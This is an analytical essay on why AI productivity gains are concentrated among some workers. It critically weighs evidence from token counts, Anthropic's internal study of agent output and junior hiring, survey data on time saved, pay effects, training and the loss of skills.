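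The estimated speed-ups are probably too high. Claude estimated them from transcripts, which don't show how long the user later spent checking the answer or fitting it into a larger project. Randomised trials with people doing whole jobs have found nothing close to a 9-fold gain. The comparison between harder and easier tasks is more believable than either estimate.

Task difficulty explains little of the gap between new and experienced users. Their prompts differ by only 0.8 years of schooling, which on Anthropic's figures would raise the speed-up from about 8.6 times to 9.2 times. Either way, AI would cut the time by nearly 90% when it succeeds. The purpose of the task probably matters more to an employer, because even a perfect answer to a personal request, such as one for a recipe, saves no working time.

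### What tokens measure

AI companies often describe heavy use in terms of tokens. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) states that among subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) draw on seven times as much of its models' "thinking capabilities" as typical users (the median). "Thinking capabilities" means reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Heavy users consumed almost three times as many per message, so they both sent more messages and asked for more work in each one. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user.

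OpenAI presents this as evidence of the "capability gap", or "capability overhang", that Benedict Evans criticised. The figures don't show that typical users are missing out, because in most activities, from phone calls to library loans, the top 5% of people do several times as much as the person in the middle. OpenAI's evidence that the gap matters comes from the same survey of 9,000 workers, in which people who use advanced features report saving more time.

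Token counts also measure what the user consumes, which can differ from what the user produces. A model generates more reasoning tokens when a question is hard, but also when a vague prompt makes it consider several interpretations. Someone who writes a clear prompt and gets the right answer on the first try would count as a lighter user.

In OpenAI's comparison of countries, Plus users in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of thinking capabilities, ahead of those in many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people there may subscribe only if they use ChatGPT intensively. The ranking therefore depends heavily on who subscribes and can't show which countries' workers get the most done.

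The same issue affects the comparison of companies in OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, which ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. The gap between the top tenth and typical firms grew from 2.6-fold in January to 8.3-fold in June. It was widest in information and technology, at 11.7-fold, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3-fold.

Agents probably explain much of this increase. By June, Codex generated 64% of the tokens that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent works in many steps, so it can use far more tokens than a chatbot to finish the same task. If a chatbot needs 1,000 tokens for a task and an agent needs 20,000, a firm that switches will appear to use AI 20 times as much while completing the same number of tasks. OpenAI also reselects the top tenth of firms each month, so the wider gap doesn't mean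 that the same firms are pulling ahead.

OpenAI uses token counts as a proxy for how much work employees ask AI to do. Token counts are reasonable evidence of that, but they don't measure whether the work was worth doing.

Seniority is another case where heavier use doesn't seem to bring more benefit. OpenAI found that six months after adopting ChatGPT, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. In the Northeastern survey, however, senior workers more often saved time. The survey result may partly reflect junior workers who don't use AI at all, whereas OpenAI looked only at users. An executive may also save more time with one long summary than a junior colleague does with a dozen quick questions.

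### Output per employee at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, comes closer to measuring output. It found that Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts as AI agents spread. By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025.

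These totals could have risen for other reasons. The company tripled in size within a year, and its revenue surged. If many more customers wanted to buy Claude, a salesperson would have closed more deals even without an agent.

The researchers therefore also followed individual engineers. They dated adoption to the first month in which an engineer used agents at least five times, and compared 192 adopters with 74 colleagues who had not adopted them. As in the GitHub study by Daniotti and colleagues, they compared each person with their own earlier record and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. If an engineer goes from 100 lines of code a day to 180 after adopting agents, while colleagues without agents go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is 60 lines, because 20 of the extra 80 would have come anyway.

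The engineers produced substantially more code after adopting agents, which is better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. But they chose when to adopt, so starting a new project could have raised both their use of agents and their output. People at an AI company who still avoid agents are also unusual, so their output may be a poor guide to what the adopters would have produced without agents.

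An agent can write a lot of code that someone later has to remove. According to Park, the researchers compared agent-written and handwritten code, matched by person, month and part of the codebase. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two at similar rates over 90 days. This makes it less likely that the extra code was simply bad, but code can also survive that long because nobody uses it.

In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees said they spent slightly less time on each kind of task but got considerably more done. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, which suggests how output can increase a lot when time savings are small. This extra work raises output without saving time, so surveys of hours saved will not count it, though it may also be less valuable than the rest.

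Few employers resemble Anthropic, whose staff build the tool they use and mostly do work that suits it. Daniotti and colleagues studied ordinary developers before agents became common and found a far smaller increase in commits. Outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the report and its framing in the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). The newspaper noted that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market.

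### Human attention as the limit

The time people have to supervise agents eventually limits how much work heavier use produces. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Once people have no more time to supervise, running more agents mostly increases the number waiting for a response.

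Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
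| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers don't have time to read most of what their agents produce. They don't need to read all of it, since much of it is intermediate steps. But they have to decide what to skip, and they may miss mistakes in the parts they don't read.

A person's attention limits how much work they can finish with agents. If each job needs 30 minutes of attention, someone who works 40 hours a week can finish at most 80 jobs, however many agents they run. Cutting that to 15 minutes per job would raise the limit to 160.

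Employees respond by building tools to manage their agents, such as an agent that sorts requests from other agents by urgency. This "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains some of that increase, but technical staff who don't manage anyone also spend 16% more time in meetings.

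Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so an employee who leaves one waiting while thinking about what to build may be using their time well.

### When heavy users create work for their colleagues

A person's output can rise while the team's falls. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Some described "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that a heavy user hands to colleagues, who then have to make sense of them. One was a seven-page set of instructions for an IT team, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Elsewhere, a chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

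Surveys of time saved measure only the sender's time. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by having AI write a memo, but six colleagues each need 10 extra minutes to understand it. The employee will report saving 30 minutes, even though the team as a whole has lost 30 minutes. The loss could be much larger if a colleague acts on a mistake in the memo.

Software built with AI can also create work later, because someone has to maintain it for years even though writing it may take only an afternoon. In the same interviews, an operations director at a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI instead of buying one, but abandoned the idea after working out the costs.

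Interviews can show that this happens but not how often. The companies were all Claude customers, and people tend to remember the most irritating examples. The problem may also come more from poor judgement than from heavy use, since the same person could send a short, checked summary. Still, a manager who rewards employees for the volume of work they produce with AI may be rewarding some of them for slowing down their colleagues.

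### What reaches employers and pay

Time saved can turn into more work, lower costs or more leisure, and employers and employees often want different outcomes. 虎嗅网 reports that in Anthropic's interviews, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

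Employers seem to expect more work where AI use is common. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. But demanding employers may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not be the cause of the higher expectations.

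A report summarised in the Journal of Accountancy found that saved time more often went into doing more work (31%) than into training and development (26%). It recommends that companies measure results instead of hours saved. *AI is saving workers hours a week*, an article on the news site The Next Web, argues that employers rarely benefit from scattered minutes unless they decide in advance what the time is for. Five spare minutes between calls are hard to use, but a free afternoon might let someone visit a client. Similarly, Anthropic found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

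There is little direct evidence on profits. OpenAI cites a 2025 study by Boston Consulting Group in which companies that led in AI had 1.7 times the revenue growth of those that lagged. But successful companies can afford to invest more in AI. OpenAI's own data show that US public companies that adopted ChatGPT had more assets, more employees and higher research spending than those that did not, and ChatGPT is unlikely to be the reason they were larger. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the company's research leaves out return on investment.

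The best evidence on pay comes from a later Danish study, in which Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys with official records of pay and hours. The study covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, according to Futurism. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours worked in any occupation. According to Fortune (2025), users saved an average of 3% of their time, and only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains was passed on to them as higher pay.

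Multiplying those figures gives an implied pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, which would be almost impossible to detect. The result is therefore consistent with real but small savings that mostly went to employers or leisure. The study appeared in 2025 and covers chatbots, so it can't show how agents have affected earnings since.

Savings across the US economy are also modest. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that in May 2026 people used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, the rise in time saved from 1.6% in late 2024 would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Official productivity figures often change by more than that from year to year, so it isn't yet possible to tell from them whether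 such a gain has occurred.

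## Whether training, practice and better models close the gap

At present, 9% of workers get more than half of the hours that AI saves. The rest may catch up if employers train them, or if better models take less skill to use. But people who delegate a task may stop learning how to do it, and a company that hires fewer beginners has fewer people who can become experts.

### What training adds

Lazer and colleagues found that about a third of the workers who use AI had received formal training from their employer. Of those with training, 83% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. The survey included about 9,000 AI users, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

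Other differences between trained and untrained users could explain the survey result, though. Employers probably offer training more often where AI suits the work, and they may also provide better tools there. Suppose AI saves at least an hour a week for 90% of users in software and finance and 60% of users in other jobs, and training makes no difference. If 77% of trained users but only 23% of untrained users work in software or finance, then 83% of trained users and 67% of untrained users will save that much time, as in the survey.

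The real groups probably don't differ that much in their jobs alone. But keen workers may also volunteer for courses, and people who have just taken one may give more generous estimates of the time AI saves them. Some employers may instead train struggling workers, which would hide part of the benefit of training.

Even if training caused the whole gap, training more users would add fairly few people to those who save time. Untrained AI users make up about 30% of all workers. If training raised the share of them who save an hour a week from 67% to 83%, the share of all workers who do so would rise from about 33% to 38%. The 55% of workers who don't use AI regularly are a larger group, but comparing trained and untrained users can't show whether training would lead them to start.

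A randomised trial avoids the selection problem. In the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a randomly chosen group of the consultants with GPT-4 received a short introduction to writing prompts. The introduction barely improved grades on the task that suited GPT-4, and those who received it did worse on the question meant to mislead GPT-4.

The lower accuracy could be due to chance, but it suggests a risk that lessons in prompting make people trust AI more without making them better at checking it. A longer course that taught checking might have the opposite effect. Telling people about the benefits doesn't seem to be enough, since the Danish workers who learned how much time ChatGPT could save them used it no more than the others did.

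Training can also work without closing the gap. A course that raised novices' success rate from 40% to 50% and experts' from 70% to 85% would help both groups but widen the gap from 30 points to 35. An employer could test for this by randomly choosing who takes a course now and who takes it in six months. It would then have to compare the quality of people's work, separately for strong and weak users, rather than ask how much time they save.

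### Learning while delegating

Someone can get better at using AI while learning less about the work itself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write code with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

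The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and may have learned by having to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the developers by how they worked:

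| How the developer used AI | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | Below 40% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | Below 40% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the result | 65% or higher |
| Asked for explanations along with the code | 65% or higher |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 65% or higher |

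Developers who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest, so learning did not always take much extra time. But each group had only a handful of people, and they chose how to work. A curious developer may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it doesn't measure how much either group would have known after a month of using Trio.

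The customer-support agents who followed their AI assistant's suggestions did learn from them, and stayed faster when the assistant stopped working. They had months of practice with similar problems and saw a good reply each time. The developers had a single session and could hand in working code without understanding it.

Anthropic found no sign in its April 2026 survey that people who delegate more feel they learn less. It sampled up to 20 sessions between mid-May and early June from each of the roughly 9,700 respondents, left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, and calculated the share of each person's sessions that were automated.

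Among respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. People who automated more were about as likely as others to report learning more, but they were more likely to think their skills had become more valuable. They were also more optimistic about their future pay and their chances of finding a new job.

This does not contradict Shen and Tamkin's result, because people can learn something with AI and still learn less than they would have by hand. A developer who uses AI to write a first program in Trio can truthfully report knowing more about Trio than before, but can't tell how much they would have learned without AI. Researchers can estimate that difference by running an experiment with a comparison group.

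People may also be thinking of different skills when they answer. A marketer might learn from Claude how to query a database while their own writing gets worse for lack of practice. They may not notice the decline until they have to write without AI. Their skills could still become more valuable during that time, if employers pay for what they produce with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't rule out this loss of skill.

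The sample leans towards people for whom AI works well. It excludes infrequent users. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12% were women. Enthusiasts may both automate more and answer more optimistically. The link between automation and optimism about work barely changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but this is a rough measure of enthusiasm, because two people who joined on the same day can differ greatly. Testing the same people without AI at the start and again a year later would give a much clearer answer.

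### Fewer junior hires

People can only learn on the job if someone hires them. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of junior people fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff. These figures come from Wilmers and colleagues' study of the company, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so these falling shares don't mean that it employs fewer juniors. Technical staff also fell from 61% to 56% of all employees. On those figures, a company of 100 people would have had about 13 junior technical employees, and about 24 after growing to 300. The number of juniors therefore probably rose by around 80%, while the company grew by 200%. Among new technical hires, the junior share fell by two-thirds, so Anthropic would be hiring as many juniors as before only if its technical hiring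 had tripled.

AI seems to be part of the reason. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, the number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. But a famous, fast-growing company can attract experienced applicants who would not have considered it two years earlier, and it may prefer them regardless of AI.

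Wilmers and colleagues also found that the company's hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge of a field and the ability to implement things. This doesn't necessarily help beginners, who may know the latest techniques but have had little chance to show judgement.

People at 58 other companies described few layoffs but less hiring in interviews that Anthropic published in November 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two had abolished jobs and laid people off because of automation. Some did not replace people who left, and a larger number found they could grow without adding staff. Nine had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Six startups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without AI.

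*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 58 companies to cover a wide range of businesses, not to represent the economy. The two-thirds figure therefore describes the companies interviewed and is little evidence about employers in general. Also, a company that hires less may be doing so at every level.

Evidence from the wider economy is weaker. In a March 2026 working paper described by TechInformed, Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared occupations by how much of their work people already do with Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations where this share was highest, but they did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into them. In July, McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

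Unemployment figures could miss the change, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different job or stay at university. In Anthropic's April survey, over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

The long-term worry is that hiring fewer juniors now will leave too few experts later, since experts start as juniors. Suppose a firm hires 30 graduates a year and half of them become senior after six years, which gives it 15 new senior people a year. If it cuts hiring to 10 graduates a year, it will eventually gain only 5 senior people a year, but the drop won't appear for six years. The firm may plan to recruit experienced people from its competitors, but that won't work if they have all made the same cut.

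The counterargument is that AI lets beginners attempt harder work sooner. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant took two months to reach a level of performance that had taken others eight to ten months. In Anthropic's interviews, a former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration rates. According to 虎嗅网, they learned from Claude that the language they were using was Python.

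Those examples only partly support the reply, because the inspector was a beginner at programming but presumably knew a lot about filtration. AI helped someone with expertise in one field work in another, and a new graduate may have no such expertise. Faster learning also can't make up for lower numbers by itself. If the firm's graduates became senior in three years instead of six, it would gain its 5 new senior people sooner, but still only 5 a year. The firm would avoid a shortage only if more of its graduates reached that level, or if each senior person could do much more with AI.

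At one law firm in the interviews, AI can now write first drafts of some legal documents, but junior lawyers who have never written one may not know whether a draft is good. To protect the way juniors learn, the firm has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the AI's drafts together. This resembles the approaches that preserved learning in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, since a junior lawyer can ask why a clause is wrong. But it takes up senior lawyers' time and helps only the juniors the firm still hires.

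Anthropic's own measures have a similar problem. They include giving staff shares in the company, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles, but "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires", according to the study as quoted by Token Runner.

### Models that supply judgement

Better models could close the gap by doing the parts of the work that now depend on the user. A model might prompt the user to specify which customers a sales report should cover, flag that two spreadsheets disagree, or warn that a discount will lose money. A novice would no longer need to know that these things matter.

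In the earlier model of time saved, a bounded task takes the expert 60 minutes without AI and the novice 120. Suppose a better AI model produces usable output 98% of the time, and each person needs only 5 minutes to prompt it and check the result. Including the occasional task they have to redo by hand, the expert averages about 6 minutes and the novice about 7, so the gap almost disappears. If the novice still needs 25 minutes to prompt and check, the novice's average is about 27 minutes. That is more than four times the expert's, compared with twice as long without AI, although the gap in minutes would still shrink.

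Besides fewer failures, novices therefore need output they can trust without a long check, and in January 2026 that still seemed some way off. McCrory said the value of an AI-written overview of research depended on the user's expertise in evaluating it, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). He added that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it.

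A model that falls short of an expert but does far better than a novice working alone could still bring the novice much closer to the expert. Models may also have enough judgement for routine jobs before they have enough for research, where the user has to decide what counts as a good answer.

People can also hand over more decisions without a better model. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a five-point scale, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher. The design of a tool can therefore change how much a user has to specify, but leaving more decisions to Claude doesn't necessarily improve the results.

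People still seem to be involved in better-paid work. Anthropic divided work conversations into thirds by the typical wage for the task. Claude wrote 34% more per turn in the top third than in the bottom third, and users took 53% more turns. If better models were already replacing the user's judgement in well-paid work, we might expect fewer turns there. But these tasks may simply be longer, and the comparison covers only one month, so it can't show whether people are becoming less involved.

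### Instructions that colleagues can reuse

An expert can also put some of that judgement into instructions that other people reuse. Suppose an accountant writes down how to close the books each month, including which records to compare and what to do when a payment falls between two months. A colleague can then give these instructions to an AI agent without knowing the rules or how to write a good prompt. The customer-support assistant spread good support workers' habits in a similar way, but it learned them from chats the company already had, whereas here the expert has to agree to write the instructions.

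Many experts have reasons not to share how they use AI. 虎嗅网 describes an assistant at a law firm whose AI-drafted letters were better than those of colleagues. Two partners asked how the assistant wrote prompts, but the assistant refused to explain, to keep the advantage. An employee elsewhere compared helping to automate their own expertise to building their own coffin. Others hid their automations because they expected to be given more work. A company that wants to spread good methods may therefore have to reward the people who share them.

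Giving everyone the same tool doesn't guarantee similar results either. One company in the interviews introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' speed and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in 2 minutes, while others still took more than 10. Part of that difference may be due to motivation rather than skill, since managers found it hard to persuade people to do twice the work and considered offering gift cards. Some reviewers may also have checked more carefully.

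Reusable instructions work best when the next case resembles the ones their author had in mind. If the accountant's company buys a foreign subsidiary, the month-end instructions may not cover exchange rates. An expert would see the problem at once, whereas a colleague who has only run the instructions might accept the wrong total. The company would still need people who understand the work, but perhaps only a few, to maintain instructions that many others use.

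### Whether the gap has started to close

If better models were making knowledge less important, the advantage of knowing more should shrink with each new generation of models. The available trends don't clearly show this. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, software workers and everyone else both succeeded more often over seven months, but the gap between them stayed at five points. That gap is between occupations, but Anthropic didn't report whether the much larger gap between novices and people who knew the subject of their task had changed.

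In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did. Both groups expected that share to rise by about the same amount over the next 12 months, so the difference between them would remain. These are forecasts, mostly by people with no special knowledge of how AI will develop.

A direct test would give experts and novices the same tasks, with some in each group using an older model and the rest a newer one. If novices gained more than experts from the newer model, the gap would be closing on those tasks. METR has compared two models this way, but it has not yet compared experts with novices.

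Such a test would still miss changes in what people attempt. Cursor's users, for example, made more complex requests as models improved. Once a model can write any spreadsheet formula correctly, a novice and an expert will do equally well at formulas. But by then the expert may be using it to find out why sales are falling in one region, which the novice might not think to ask.
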